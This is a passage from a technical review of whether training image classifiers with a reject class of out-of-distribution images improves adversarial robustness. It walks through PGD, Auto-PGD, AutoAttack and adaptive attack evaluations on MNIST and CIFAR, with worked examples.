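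Abbasi and colleagues call it only "possible" that a successful attack needs more steps or more distortion. They did not measure either quantity.

It is also unclear how much of the result comes from natural images. The main text describes the attacked networks as trained on a natural out-of-distribution set, but the appendix describes augmented networks that were also trained to reject 15,000 blends of images from two different classes. These blends lie between the classes, where an attack is likely to pass, and adding them made a large difference in the transfer tests. If the attacked networks were trained on the blends, they may account for many of the encounters.

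### What did the 2020 thesis add?

Abbasi's thesis has a more direct count. For 1,000 test digits and 1,000 test photographs, Abbasi recorded whether each white-box attack ended in a fooling class, the reject class or the true class. Rejected attacks are counted separately and stay in the total, which removes the ambiguity about discarded images. The attacks were DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method (untargeted and targeted) and PGD.

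On digits, a large share of the attacks on the augmented network ended in the reject class and a smaller share in a fooling class, while most attacks on the naive network succeeded. On photographs, the share rejected equaled or slightly exceeded the share that fooled the network, so no more than about half of the attacks can have succeeded. This roughly matches the 49.28% for untargeted attacks in February 2018, although the later count covers different attacks and a differently trained network.

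DeepFool and the targeted attack unexpectedly produced images that the augmented network rejected, even though Abbasi had excluded the reject class from their possible targets. One possible reason is that DeepFool's linear approximation is inaccurate near curved borders, so a step towards a fooling class can land in the reject class. The standard version of DeepFool may have stopped there because the label had changed, whereas an attacker would have continued.

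The DeepFool comparison covers only the final labels, so it doesn't show whether successful attacks needed larger changes on the augmented network than on the naive one. DeepFool could also have been used to compare this distortion.

The networks in this test were definitely trained on blended images as well as natural ones, so the results apply to the combination and don't replicate the 2018 experiment with natural images alone. Abbasi claims more robustness only to some types of attack and notes that an adaptive attack might still avoid the reject class. Jatho et al., in *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, later adapted several attacks to classifiers with a reject class and found that adding one does not solve the problem by itself.

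An appendix to the thesis reports PGD attacks on the augmented network for photographs, with a step size of 0.005 and a range of iteration counts and perturbation budgets. As before, images that the network rejected did not count as successes. The highest success rate was about 35%, but the appendix gives no matching results for a naive network, so we can't tell from this figure alone how much harder the attack had become.

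Abbasi calls these attacks adaptive because they use the augmented network's own gradients. But they still maximise the ordinary loss, and Abbasi attributes their low success rate to this, because it drives images into the reject region.

The success rate also fell as the budget grew. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the share of images with an adversarial version within the budget can't fall. At the larger budgets, PGD must therefore have missed adversarial images that it had found at smaller ones.

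## How do step size, iteration count and perturbation size change the result?

In Abbasi's thesis, PGD succeeds less often at larger perturbation budgets, which shows that an attack's settings can change the result even when the classifier stays the same. A simplified example shows how step size, number of steps and perturbation budget each affect the result.

### An attack along a line

Suppose an attack moves a picture of a 3 along a straight line through the input space, with distance measured as the change per pixel. The naive classifier's label changes from 3 to 8 at 0.16. The augmented classifier's label changes from 3 to "reject" at 0.10 and from "reject" to 8 at 0.25. The reject class makes the nearest fooling image on this line 56% farther away, but the augmented classifier also stops giving the correct answer earlier.

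With steps of 0.03, the attack needs six steps to fool the naive classifier and nine to fool the augmented one. One step of 0.20 fools the naive classifier. On the augmented classifier, the first step of 0.20 ends in the reject region and the second reaches 0.40, overshooting the start of the fooling class at 0.25.

| Step size | Steps needed, naive | Steps needed, augmented | Final distortion, naive | Final distortion, augmented |
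|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0.13 | 2 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Every row compares the same two classifiers, but the increase measured by final distortion is 50%, 0% or 100%, depending on the step size. Only the smallest steps give a figure close to the true increase of 56%.

With a perturbation budget of ε = 0.20, no attack can fool the augmented classifier along this line, whatever its step size and however long it runs. With ε = 0.30, an attack can fool both classifiers, but if a tester stops after eight steps of 0.03, the image has only reached 0.24 and the augmented classifier still rejects it. In both cases, the tester would record that the attack fooled the naive classifier and failed against the augmented one. The first failure happens because the budget is too small, and the second because the attack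 stopped one step too early.

A pixel can move by at most Kα in K steps of size α, so Kα must be at least ε for the attack to reach the edge of its budget. Eight steps of 0.03 test a budget of only 0.24, even if the reported budget is 0.30. In practice, an attack needs more than this minimum because some pixels move back and forth as the gradient changes. If the attack starts from a random point, a pixel may also have to cross from one edge of its permitted range to the other, which takes 2ε/α steps.

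A real attack can also change direction. The nearest fooling image may lie off this line, perhaps only 0.17 away, so the distance of 0.25 along it is an upper bound on the augmented classifier's minimum distortion.

### Why can small steps get stuck?

So far, every step has moved the image further out, but the loss that a standard untargeted attack maximizes can peak inside a reject region.

Suppose that the loss on the augmented classifier peaks at a perturbation size of 0.22, falls until 0.25, and then rises again. Steps of 0.03 take the image to 0.21 and then to 0.24, where the gradient points backwards. The next step returns the image to 0.21, and the attack alternates between 0.21 and 0.24 however many iterations it runs. Steps of 0.20 take the image to 0.20 and then past the dip to 0.40, where the classifier labels it an 8.

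Small steps lead to a peak in the wrong region here, although they usually help because they follow the loss closely. A large step can jump over a reject region narrower than the step, but it can also jump over a fooling region. If the fooling class occupied only the range from 0.25 to 0.35, steps of 0.20 would miss it.

The small-step attack would fail in this example even with a budget of 0.30 and a million steps. Its failure doesn't measure the distance to the fooling class, which still begins at 0.25. A tester can look for such cases by trying several step sizes and starting points, or by changing the attack's objective.

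### What could the 2018 attacks reach?

After the two uncapped steps that Abbasi and Gagné used, a pixel has normally either returned to its original value or moved by the full 0.4 for digits and 0.06 for photographs. (Pixels that reach the limits of the brightness range are an exception.)

On the line in the example, this attack would fool both classifiers, because its second step clears the reject region. The real augmented digit classifier was harder to fool. If the published success rates cover all the attacked images, about 63% of the untargeted attacks failed after two steps, so at least 63% of those that failed after one step also failed after two. Most of the one-step failures therefore can't be explained by reject regions so narrow that a second step in the same direction would cross them. Either the regions extended further, or the second gradient pointed in a different direction.

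In August, Abbasi and colleagues ran an iterative attack with a cap on perturbation size. On both digits and photographs, the attack could reach that cap in 10 of its 20 steps, leaving 10 for corrections. Even so, 20 steps may be too few for the search to finish.

The two sets of settings can give opposite results for the same classifier. On the line, the capped attack would stop inside the reject region at 0.20, its limit for digits, while the uncapped attack would continue to 0.40 and succeed. Both results would be correct for the changes each attack allows.

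Extra iterations in an uncapped attack both lengthen the search and allow larger changes. Capping the change separates these effects, because if a tester raises K while holding ε fixed, any additional successes must come from the longer search.

### What would success curves show?

A success rate at one perturbation budget ε and one iteration count K can't show why attacks failed. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which covers 15 attacks and 16 defended models, instead plots accuracy or attack success rate against the perturbation budget and, separately, against the number of iterations or queries to the model.

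The first curve shows the attack's success rate at each perturbation size ε. As ε grows, more images have an adversarial version within distance ε, so an attacker who accepts more visible changes can fool the classifier more often. If the attack always found the nearest adversarial image, the curve's height at ε would be the share of images whose minimum distortion is at most ε, and the curve would cross 50% at the median minimum distortion.

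The second curve shows whether the attack has converged. At a fixed ε, the success rate rises with the number of steps K, then levels off when further steps produce almost no new adversarial examples.

If a reject class increases the distance to the nearest adversarial example, the attack needs a larger perturbation size ε to reach the same success rate, no matter how many iterations K it runs. As K grows, its success rate levels off lower than it does against the naive classifier, at least at values of ε where the extra distance matters. If the reject class only slows the search, the attack needs more iterations but eventually reaches the same success rate as it does against the naive classifier. At small K, it needs a larger ε to match that rate, but the difference shrinks as K grows.

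An attack's success rate levels off at a low value whether the attack is stuck or the distance to the decision boundary has grown. Only running a different attack can distinguish the two cases. The figures below are invented success rates at a fixed ε.

| Invented classifier | 20 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps, best of several attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Augmented, adds distance | 50% | 52% | 53% |
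| Augmented, slows the search | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Augmented, traps this attack | 50% | 52% | 95% |

The three augmented classifiers look identical after 20 steps, and two of them still do after 1,000.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that attacks with many steps do better than single-step attacks, and that the success rate never falls as the allowed perturbation grows. The PGD results in Abbasi's thesis fail the second check.

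Another check is to allow very large perturbations. An attacker allowed an L∞ perturbation of 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so an ordinary classifier can do no better than guess. An augmented classifier could reject the grey image, but it has to accept real digits. The median L2 distance from a digit image to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. An attacker allowed an L2 perturbation of 9 could therefore replace at least half of the digit images with real images of a different digit, so no accurate digit classifier can have a median minimum distortion above 9. By the inferred L2 norms, Abbasi and Gagné's successful attacks changed digit images by about 5, more than half of that limit.

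### How does Auto-PGD choose its steps?

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which gave no better final results. More iterations therefore don't necessarily make an attack stronger. They also developed Auto-PGD, a version that adjusts the step size as it runs, so the user sets only the number of iterations.

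Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, which is enough to carry a pixel from one edge of its permitted range to the other. Each later move combines three-quarters of the new gradient step with a quarter of the previous move. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves its step size if either of these conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the attack did not halve its step size there.

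After halving its step size, the attack resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. The checkpoints get closer together, so the attack searches widely at first and more finely later. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the attack halves its step size at all eight, the step size falls from 2ε to ε/128.

On the line with ε = 0.30, the first step would move the image to 0.60, and clipping would bring it back to 0.30. That point is already past the reject region, so the attack would succeed at once. But resuming from the point with the highest loss can be a drawback against an augmented classifier, which may reject that point. Adapting the step size doesn't solve this problem, because the attack's objective causes it.

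Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 networks. Where it did worse, a fixed step of 2ε usually worked best, which they attribute to defences that hide or distort the gradient. This fits the line example, where long jumps succeeded after small steps got stuck.

Adapting the step size lowered mean robust accuracy only slightly, from 54.84% under the fixed-step version that was most often strongest to 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Changing Auto-PGD's loss function lowered the mean much further, to 48.53%.

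### What does AutoAttack add?

Croce and Hein combined Auto-PGD with other methods in a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks: two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, a gradient attack called FAB that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the classifier's output scores. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four fools the classifier. The test is still in use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it and relies on RobustBench, a public benchmark that uses AutoAttack to rank defences.

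Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. Robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero for one MNIST defence, but only from 47.04% to 44.04% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues.

Gradient attacks can make a defence look more robust than it is. Another CIFAR-10 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. The two versions of Auto-PGD lowered its accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, while FAB left it at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. Most images therefore had adversarial versions within the perturbation budget, but the gradient attacks often failed to find them.

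The defence did make gradient attacks harder, but it gave far less protection than the results of those attacks suggested. An augmented classifier could have the same weakness, so testing one with a gradient-free attack would be useful, but neither of the 2018 papers that tested white-box attacks includes such a test.

### Can an attack measure distance directly?

Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so they produce a distance for each image instead of only showing whether the attack succeeds at one perturbation budget. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are early examples. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) converts Auto-PGD into a minimum-norm attack. The converted attack starts with a budget based on an estimate of the distance to the class boundary. It shrinks the budget towards the smallest change that has worked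 after each success and expands it after each failure.

On the augmented classifier in the line example, such an attack might fail with a budget of 0.20, succeed with 0.28, and then narrow the search until it ends just past 0.25. Once a tester has these distances for all the images, they can plot the whole success curve over ε without running more attacks. A fixed-budget attack can produce similar distances if the tester runs it at many values of ε and keeps the smallest successful change for each image. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) compares the two kinds of attack this way.

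The tester also has to redefine success for an augmented classifier. Scionis and colleagues count any label other than the true one as a success, as AutoAttack does. By that rule, the attack would return 0.10 for the augmented classifier, where rejection begins, and 0.16 for the naive one. The augmented classifier would appear easier to attack, even though the nearest image that fools it, rather than being rejected, is further away.

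*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) plots the median distance against the number of queries. It shows no line when an attack succeeded on fewer than half of the images. This avoids the selection problem in Abbasi and Gagné's averages.

These distances are still only upper bounds, so a tester who wants to show that a reject class adds distance should put the most effort into attacking the augmented classifier, where a weak attack would exaggerate the gain. A weak attack on the naive classifier would understate it.

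Scionis and colleagues use the same reasoning to save computing time. They measure computation in queries, counting both the forward passes that compute the classifier's output and the backward passes that compute gradients. If a new defence already looks worse after 4,000 queries per image than an established one does after 12,000, more queries can't improve its result. If it looks better, the test has to continue.

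### How much do results depend on the attack?

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Attacks were scored against the smallest change that any of them had found for each image, and an attack that always matches this scores 100%.

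For L∞ changes on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 97.5% and the iterative fast gradient sign attack scored 94.6%. The single-step version scored 62.9% and one implementation of DeepFool scored 46.8%, which put both among the five worst. Abbasi and colleagues used both of these weaker methods in August 2018. However, both took less computing time than Auto-PGD under the same limit. The single-step attack used 60 passes and DeepFool about 260, compared with about 1,500 for Auto-PGD.

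Results also varied between implementations of the same attack. On ImageNet photographs, one library's version of Auto-PGD scored 97% for L∞ changes, while the original code scored 39.1%. The two versions used different default losses. On CIFAR-10, measuring distortion as the sum of the absolute changes, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9% and another library's version about 26%. That library used five random starts instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. The attack's name and the number of passes are therefore not enough to reproduce a result.

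Step size mattered here too. None of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size, and many of the highest-ranked ones reduced the step size as they ran.

Scionis and colleagues followed up this work in July 2026 with combinations of minimum-norm attacks limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the combinations using 17 adversarially trained networks and tested them on 13 others. At the usual L∞ budgets, the largest combination left robust accuracy an average of only 0.2 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. Raising the limit from 4,000 to 12,000 queries lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

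The differences were larger for L2 perturbations. Robust accuracy under the new combination was 1.5 points lower on average, and on one ImageNet network it was 15.5% instead of 20.3%.

Strong attacks now mostly give similar results on adversarially trained networks, particularly for L∞ perturbations. They may still be unreliable on a classifier with a reject class, because they can move an input into the reject region, which these networks don't have.

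The perturbation budget, ε, affects how defences compare. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε for L2 attacks, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Some pairs swapped places only at budgets above the standard one. A comparison between a naive and an augmented classifier at a single setting, like Abbasi and Gagné's, could also change with the budget.

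## Does the effect survive an attacker who plans for the reject class?

An attacker can change the attack's objective as well as its steps and budget. A standard untargeted attack is a weak test of a reject class because raising the loss on the true class can lead to a rejection. An adaptive attacker chooses an objective that counts a rejection as a failure.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) classifies attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker builds adversarial images on an undefended network, unaware of the defence. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the defence's parameters and designs the attack to get past it. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the network, but has to train a copy to attack.

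The 2018 transfer tests come closest to the zero-knowledge case. In the white-box tests, the attacker had the augmented classifier's parameters but still used the ordinary objective for the untargeted attack.

### What should the attack aim for?

For a target class t, an adaptive attack can lower the quantity

$$g_t(x') = \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x')$$

where i runs over all the other outputs, including the true class and the reject class. This is the second term of the Carlini-Wagner objective without its lower limit of −κ. It is negative only when the target's logit is higher than every other logit, so the classifier neither recognises the image correctly nor rejects it. An attacker who would accept any wrong digit can run the attack once for each of the nine and keep the smallest change that works.

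The invented logits below show how the two objectives can disagree about a picture of a 3.

| Image | Logit for 3 | Logit for 8 | Reject logit | Answer | Ordinary loss (attack raises it) | g₈ (attack lowers it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Altered, version 1 | 5 | 6 | 9 | Reject | 4.07 | 3 |
| Altered, version 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3.35 | −1 |

Version 2 fools the classifier, but version 1, which the classifier rejects, has the higher ordinary loss. An attack that keeps the image with the highest loss would therefore return version 1. Starting from version 1, following the gradient of the ordinary loss mostly raises the reject logit further, while following the gradient of g₈ lowers the reject logit and raises the logit for 8.

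Abbasi and Gagné's targeted attack already had a suitable objective, because it never targeted the reject class. But it took only two large steps, towards the least likely class, which is usually hard to reach. An attacker who needs only a wrong answer would also try easier classes. The success rates of about 36% on digits and 59% on photographs are therefore best read as the least a more thorough attacker could achieve with changes of the same size.

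### What happened to an earlier reject class?

A year before Abbasi and Gagné's experiments, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested a classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs. They trained an ordinary network, made adversarial versions of its training data, and trained a new network to put those versions in the extra class. Adversarial inputs made up a third of each training batch. These inputs lie much closer to the task data than printed letters do, so the extra class had examples from the region where attacks take place.

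They then attacked the new network directly. On MNIST, it rejected at least 99.78% of fast gradient sign images with ε of 0.2 or more. They also used a saliency-map attack, which repeatedly changes the few features that most help produce a wrong answer. They never let this attack target the extra class. The attack succeeded on 16.22% of the digits, and the network rejected nearly all the rest.

The protection depended heavily on which attack generated the training examples. A digit network trained to reject only fast gradient sign images misclassified 90.37% of saliency-map images and rejected the other 9.63%. A network trained on saliency-map images instead had an error rate of only 2.95% on fast gradient sign images at ε = 0.275.

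Grosse and colleagues' best-known figure, a 150% increase in the perturbation an attacker needs, comes from a separate test on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps. The classifier in that test uses yes-or-no features to separate malware from harmless software. Before the defence, the saliency-map attack succeeded almost every time and changed an average of 2.3 features. Adding the extra class did not lower the success rate, but the attack then had to change an average of 5.8 features.

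They also tried a less efficient version of the attack, which needed 6.6 changes even without a defence. After they trained the extra class on examples from this version, it could no longer fool the network with up to 90 changes. The defence appeared to stop this version altogether, whereas it appeared only to increase the distortion the better attack needed to succeed.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence for MNIST, using images from their own attack to train the extra class. The network rejected 98.5% of new adversarial images generated against an undefended network, and correctly classified half of the rest. They then ran the same attack on the defended network. The extra class is one more logit, so the attack's usual targeted objective already required the target class's logit to exceed it.

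The attack succeeded on every image, so the rejection rate fell from 98.5% to zero. The attacker needed only slightly larger changes to the images, with the average L2 distance rising 10%, from 2.05 on the undefended network to 2.26 on the defended one.

The defence did worse on CIFAR-10, for which Grosse and colleagues had claimed no protection. Even when the attacker ignored the defence, detecting 70% of attacked photographs meant rejecting 40% of ordinary ones. When the attacker targeted the defence, the distortion required rose by less than 5%.

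The attacker didn't need access to the defended network either. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained one defended network on each half, and used the first to attack the second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average distance of 5.3. Between two undefended networks, the success rate was also 98% and the average distance was 5.1.

### Did other forms of rejection do better?

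Abbasi and Gagné proposed a different defence based on rejection in 2017, before they turned to outside images. It combines one general digit classifier with 20 specialists. For each digit, one specialist covers the digits that attacks most often turn it into, and another covers the rest. When the classifiers disagree about an image, their average confidence tends to be low, so the system can reject the image.

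He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked this system with a single objective that included the general classifier and every specialist covering the target digit. They started from 100 random test digits, excluding any the system misclassified, and chose targets at random. They counted an attack as successful only if the system's confidence in the wrong digit was above 99.97%, its average confidence on ordinary images.

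All the attacks succeeded, with an average L2 distance of 3.87, compared with 3.65 for a single network with a similarly strict confidence requirement. The defence had lowered confidence on images from attacks that weren't designed to beat it, but an attacker who planned for it needed only 6% more distortion than against the single network.

Neither of these systems was trained on natural out-of-distribution samples, so the results don't directly apply to classifiers that were. A reject class trained on varied out-of-distribution images might cover directions in input space that one trained on attacked digits misses. Grosse and colleagues considered the most extreme version of this idea, training the extra class on samples from the whole input space except where the task classes lie. They thought it should work in theory but was infeasible in practice.

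The UC Berkeley dissertation *Background and Occlusion Defenses Against Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Patches* proposes a method closer to Abbasi and Gagné's. It trains with one large, diverse class of background images, intended to fill the space around the borders of the task classes. On EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters to MNIST's digits, this background class helped detect simple attacks but not advanced ones. Jatho and colleagues later found that a reject class isn't enough by itself, which is consistent with this result.

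The table compares the results on handwritten digits. It includes a defence that switches off random parts of the network, which Carlini and Wagner found the hardest to defeat of the ten they tested.

| Defence and attack | Success rate | Average L2 without defence | Average L2 with defence | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, direct attack | 100% | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Extra class, attack built on a copy | 98% | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% |
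| Ensemble of specialists, direct attack | 100% | 3.65 | 3.87 | 6% |
| Random switching, direct attack | 98% | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |

The distances without a defence differ because the tests counted different results as a successful attack. An image usually needs a larger change to transfer to another network, or to produce a very confident wrong answer, than to barely fool one network.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks on an undefended network changed images by an average distance of 2.05, less than half the distance of about 5 inferred for Abbasi and Gagné's successful attacks on digits. The networks were different, but the gap suggests that Abbasi and Gagné's steps were much too long to measure how close the nearest adversarial digit was.

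### What is gradient masking?

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient unreliable for finding adversarial images without eliminating those images. Grosse and colleagues use it to explain why two earlier defences, adversarial training and defensive distillation, had failed against transfer attacks. In their view, these defences changed the gradients without correcting the model's errors, so an attacker could still find the errors using another model.

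A network can mask its gradients, for example by producing probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient almost vanishes, or by including a rounding step that has no useful gradient. A reject class can have a similar effect even when the gradient is accurate, because following the gradient raises the ordinary loss but leads to a rejection. To avoid this, the attacker needs a different objective.

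An attacker may need to change the objective more than once. The random-switching defence runs an image through the network many times, each time with different units turned off, and rejects the image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first treated this variation as the score of an extra class and combined it with the network's logits. The defence still detected 60% of the resulting images.

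They traced the problem to the objective's measure of variation, which came from probabilities. These can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single constant c balanced misclassification against distortion. They then fixed several random versions of the network and looked for one image that would fool them all. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Their first attempt was also an adaptive attack, but stopping there would have made the defence look stronger than it was.

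### Which checks did the 2018 classifiers pass?

Comparing attack success rates is one way to check for masking. A white-box attacker can run any transfer attack, so the best white-box success rate can't be lower than the transfer success rate at the same perturbation budget. If a transfer attack does better than the white-box attack tested, the white-box attack has missed some adversarial images. The same is true if the white-box attack's success rate falls when the budget increases.

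| Check | Sign of masking | Evidence from augmented classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack | It succeeds more often than the white-box attack | Mixed results on digits |
| More steps | Success stays low although other attacks succeed | Abbasi and Gagné mention a rise but give no figures |
| Larger budget | Success falls | Success fell in Abbasi's 2020 thesis |
| Very large budget | Many attacks still fail | No such test in 2018 |
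| Attack without gradients | It succeeds more often than the gradient attack | No such test in 2018 |
| Objective that avoids rejection | It succeeds more often than the ordinary attack | Only the two-step targeted attack in February 2018 |

The transfer results on digits are reassuring for one attack and worrying for another. Transferred fast gradient sign images fooled the augmented classifier 15.66% of the time, well below the 37.39% for the two-step white-box version. But in Abbasi and colleagues' transfer tests, 83.83% of the DeepFool images fooled a digit network trained with letters. Those images were made without using that network's gradients, yet they succeeded more than twice as often as the two-step white-box attack did on a similar network.

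This comparison is inexact because the figures come from separate experiments and DeepFool has no fixed budget. But DeepFool looks for small changes, while the two-step attack could change a pixel by up to 0.4, so a larger budget is unlikely to explain DeepFool's success. More likely, many of the digits on which the white-box attack failed still had adversarial versions nearby.

The falling success rate in the thesis is a clearer sign of masking, but it doesn't show how many adversarial images PGD missed or how much distance the reject class added.

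Carlini and Wagner recommend testing defences on more than MNIST, reporting how many ordinary images each defence rejects, and running a strong iterative attack that minimises an objective designed to get past the defence. The 2018 papers do the first two but not the third.

This test would have been fairly simple to run, since the Carlini-Wagner attack works unmodified on a classifier with a reject class. Abbasi and colleagues used that attack in August 2018 but did not measure how far it had to move each image to reach a fooling class. Running it on several naive and augmented networks, for every wrong target class, would give an average distance for each type of network, and the two could then be compared.

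### Can an attacker move images across the rejection border?

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested whether methods for detecting unfamiliar images still work under attack. The detectors they examined score each image by how likely it is to belong to the task, and several had been trained on images from outside the task. The attacks were end-to-end, meaning they used the gradient of the detector's own score.

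They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen task image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outside image. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. They attacked the existing detectors with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), which is close to the size of one step in Abbasi and Gagné's attack on photographs. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight sets of outside images.

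| Detector's training | No attack | Attack on task images | Attack on outside images | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked task images, unaltered outside images | 0.780 | 0.544 | 0.527 | 0.285 |
| Attacked task images, attacked outside images | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| New method by Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

When the attack changed both task images and outside images, all the existing detectors did worse than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The best of those tested on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.415. This is the hardest condition because the attack lowers the scores of task images and raises those of outside images, which in effect doubles the attack's budget. When the attack changed only one kind of image, several detectors stayed above 0.5.

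The new method trains a detector on attacked images from both inside and outside the task, together with artificial examples of unfamiliar features. Its AUROC was 0.693 under a PGD attack of 100 steps, compared with 10 steps for the other detectors. It also passed the transfer check, with an AUROC of at least 0.865 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues built the attacked images on seven other detectors.

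These attacks show that small changes can move images across the border between acceptance and rejection in both directions, even after training on outside images. One attack gets an outside image, such as a letter, accepted, and the other gets a task image rejected. An augmented digit classifier has to resist a different attack, one that turns a 3 into an accepted 8, and these results don't directly measure how often that happens.

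Azizmalayeri and colleagues also show that robustness results depend on the attack's objective. The reported robustness of one earlier defence came from attacks on its classifier rather than its detector. When they repeated that kind of attack, classification accuracy fell to 41.9%, but the detector's AUROC was still 0.813. When they attacked the detector instead, its AUROC fell to 0.544, while accuracy stayed at 77.7%. To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker has to defeat both parts with the same image, and attacking each part separately doesn't measure how often that would succeed.

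### When is extra cost worth having?

A defence can be useful even if an attacker can get past it. Carlini and Wagner say random switching was the only one of the ten defences they did not completely break. On CIFAR-10, it increased the distortion an attack needed about fivefold, which made a direct attack roughly as difficult as a transfer attack. They count this as a success, although the altered photographs still looked normal to a person.

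By the same standard, the extra class achieved little. An L2 distance of 2.05 spread over a digit's 784 pixels is a root-mean-square change of 0.073 per pixel, and a distance of 2.26 is a change of 0.081. A person would hardly notice the difference between the two images.

Extra changes may matter more in malware, because an attacker has to keep the program working. Going from 2.3 altered features to 5.8 could create three or four more chances to break it. Grosse and colleagues let the attack alter any feature and didn't check whether the apps still worked, so the difficulty of a real attack could rise by more or less than the 150% increase in altered features.

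Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that Carlini and Wagner's type of attack defeats their defence, but point out that it takes more computation than the attacks they had tested. In He and colleagues' experiments, each adversarial image took up to three minutes. That is a small obstacle for someone who wants to alter one cheque. At three minutes each, a million images would take one machine almost six years, working on one at a time, though an attacker could divide the work among many machines.

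An attacker may also have to find out that the defence exists. In another DREBIN experiment, Grosse and colleagues built attacks on a substitute network and tried them on the defended one. With an ordinary substitute, 0.8% of the attacked apps fooled the defended network, which rejected 98.6%. When the substitute copied the defence by having its own extra class, 35.8% fooled the defended network, about 45 times the earlier rate, though most attacks still failed.

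## Which outside images help, and must they be natural?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from transfer attacks, so it shows which attacked images a classifier rejects, not how hard a white-box attack on it would be. In the 2018 tests, Abbasi and colleagues tried the same attacked images on several classifiers whose reject classes were trained on different images.

Most attacks altered 2,000 test images per task. The Carlini-Wagner attack is slow, so it was run on only 100 images with two target classes each, which makes 200 attacked images. With so few, a difference of a few percentage points could easily be chance.

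### How did they choose the outside images?

The August 2018 paper proposes choosing the set of outside images that the naive classifier spreads most evenly across the task classes. The classifier labels every image in each candidate set, and a histogram shows how many images it puts in each class. If nearly all the images end up in a few classes, they probably lie near those classes only, and learning to reject them would leave the space around the other classes unchanged.

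For CIFAR-10, Abbasi and colleagues compared the filtered CIFAR-100 images with SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The naive network put most of the house numbers in only five of its ten classes and spread the CIFAR-100 images more evenly. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, they compared LSUN, a set of scene photographs, with TinyImageNet, a set of shrunken photographs of many kinds of object. The TinyImageNet images were spread more evenly across the classes.

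The table gives each classifier's error rate on the attacked images.

| Transferred attack | CIFAR-10, naive | CIFAR-10, rejects SVHN | CIFAR-10, rejects CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, naive | CIFAR-100, rejects LSUN | CIFAR-100, rejects TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 63.84% | 62.35% | 31.29% | 32.33% | 26.96% | 16.00% |
| Targeted | 63.76% | 68.67% | 31.75% | 40.07% | 35.22% | 18.01% |
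| Iterative | 48.81% | 47.50% | 32.79% | 77.80% | 68.40% | 50.45% |
| DeepFool | 43.18% | 46.07% | 22.58% | 22.80% | 23.22% | 22.32% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 57.50% | 46.00% | 35.00% | 25.50% | 24.00% | 17.50% |

On CIFAR-10, training with house numbers as the outside images hardly changed the error rate under the fast gradient sign attack, while training with CIFAR-100 images halved it. The network trained with house numbers had learned to recognise those but not unfamiliar images in general, so it rejected none of the LSUN scenes and only 0.55% of the TinyImageNet photographs.

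The choice of outside images mattered less on CIFAR-100. Neither set made a clear difference against DeepFool. Against the fast gradient sign attack, adding TinyImageNet lowered the error rate by 16 points, but the share of correct answers fell even more, from 67.67% to 50.15%. The augmented network therefore rejected many images that the naive network had classified correctly.

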